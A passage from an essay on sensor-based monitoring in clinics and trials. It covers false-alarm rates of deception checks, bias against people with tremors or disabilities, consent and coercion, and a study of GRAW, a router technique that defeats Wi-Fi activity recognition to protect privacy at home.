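A second check can narrow the group of suspects. If it had a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 38 deceivers and 15 honest patients would fail both. About 71% of those who failed both would be deceivers, which could justify a serious conversation, but the rest would be innocent. If a tremor made honest patients fail both checks, the second would clear far fewer of them.

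Repeated checks add to the problem. If the first check ran every month and its errors were independent, the chance that an honest patient received at least one flag in a year would be

$$1 - 0.84^{12} \approx 0.88$$

In practice, the check would probably flag many of the same people each time, because false alarms would often be caused by a lasting feature of how a person moves. Suppose 100 of the 950 honest patients have a tremor, and the check wrongly flags 40 of them and 112 of the other 850. Overall specificity is still 84%, but the false-alarm rate is 40% for people with a tremor and about 13% for everyone else. A company that published only the overall figure would hide this difference.

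Disabilities and body differences can cause this kind of error. The FDA warns that software designed to count healthy people's steps may not work for people with Parkinson's disease who shuffle. It also lists skin colour and body shape among the factors that could affect a sleep monitor's readings. A programme should measure false alarms separately for each group it serves and offer another way to take part when the device doesn't work for someone, so that a wheelchair user, for example, doesn't have to keep proving that they really took no steps.

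Staff should respond to a flag by first checking for innocent explanations, such as a flat battery, a software update or a device on the wrong wrist. They can then tell the patient what the record shows and ask what happened. If doubt remains, they can offer a biological check or an observed dose. A penalty should require independent evidence, and someone who was not involved in the first decision should hear any appeal.

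Care should continue in the meantime. A patient who is wrongly flagged and loses permission to take methadone home may have to travel to a clinic every day, and could lose a job or leave treatment. Staff may still need to act at once if a reading suggests immediate danger, such as an overdose, but they can do that without accusing anyone.

### When fooling a sensor protects privacy

Some people have good reason to want activity recognition to fail. People at home may not know that a device is using Wi-Fi signals to infer what they are doing, and they can't take it off like a watch.

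*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026) proposes using evasion as a defence. Its system, GRAW, runs on the home's router and adds a computed disturbance to the part of each Wi-Fi signal that other devices use to measure how the signal changed while crossing the room. This distorts the measurements that a device would use to recognise activities.

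The router does not need information about which recognition model the other device uses or when that model starts each window. The researchers first trained their own model on earlier recordings of the same kinds of activity and computed changes that would fool it. They then trained a second program to produce similar changes from only the most recent measurements, so it can work while the person is still moving.

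Kim and colleagues tested GRAW against seven recognition models with data from five environments. GRAW could reduce the accuracy of all seven to that of random guessing. In a live test with programmable radios, it cut accuracy by more than half while 99.7% of data packets still arrived. Reducing accuracy to the level of guessing required a stronger disturbance, which would affect the connection more.

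In the live test, the disturbance was 4 decibels weaker than the signal it altered, which works out to about 63% of the signal's amplitude. Its size hardly matters here, because the person wants to defeat the recogniser and doesn't need to hide the attempt. One defence, which filters the measurements before classification, made GRAW noticeably less effective.

GRAW's privacy protection could reduce safety. In one test, the disturbance reduced the recognition of falls almost to zero, while running was much easier to recognise. If an older person in the same home relied on Wi-Fi sensing to call for help after a fall, GRAW could prevent the call. Kim and colleagues leave to future work the problem of blocking unauthorised sensing without harming legitimate sensing. They also acknowledge that a router can't currently detect whether another device is recognising activities, so users would have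 to turn the protection on themselves. Ordinary Wi-Fi chips can't make the necessary changes to the signal, so manufacturers would have to add that capability.

The clinical case for reliable data is strongest when someone has agreed to be monitored and other people will act on the result, as in insulin treatment and clinical trials. Someone who blocks a hidden sensor in their own home has not agreed to be monitored. The same technique can therefore be reasonable in one setting and harmful in another, and a law banning all interference with activity recognition would remove a useful protection against monitoring without consent.

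### Consent and pressure

Consent is a weaker reason for a person to provide honest data if they did not know what they were agreeing to. FDA recommends that the consent process explain what the device collects, how researchers will use and monitor the data, and who may see the data and for how long. It also warns that an app's terms of service may let the manufacturer or other companies receive the data, and suggests that sponsors negotiate different terms for the trial where appropriate.

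Participants should know if a trial checks for deception. Researchers can keep the dates of random checks secret while explaining that checks will take place, what a flag means and what could follow from it. A check that recognises a participant's heartbeat needs its own explanation, because the stored pattern might identify them elsewhere. Participants should also know whether an insurer, employer or court could obtain the record.

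Consent is also less voluntary when refusal carries a penalty. US rules require researchers to minimise coercion and undue influence, but an insurer's discount scheme or a clinic's monitoring programme may not count as research. A patient who must wear a band to get methadone has little freedom to refuse, and faking a reading may be the only way to keep any part of the day private.

Programmes can reduce both the pressure on participants and the deception by making sure people lose less when they are honest. In VOICE, many women apparently hid that they weren't using the products so they could keep their health care and HIV testing. A trial could promise that participants who stop taking the drug will keep their care, and pay them for attending visits and giving blood samples whatever the samples show. That would remove much of the reason to lie, although a treatment that rewards the behaviour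 itself can't remove as much.

A pause button could help in those programmes. Patients would press it to stop recording for an hour without losing any reward, up to a weekly limit, and the software would mark the hour as missing. Some people would use the pause to hide a cigarette, so the programme would still need occasional breath tests. But an hour marked as missing is more useful to a clinician than an hour of readings from somebody else's wrist.
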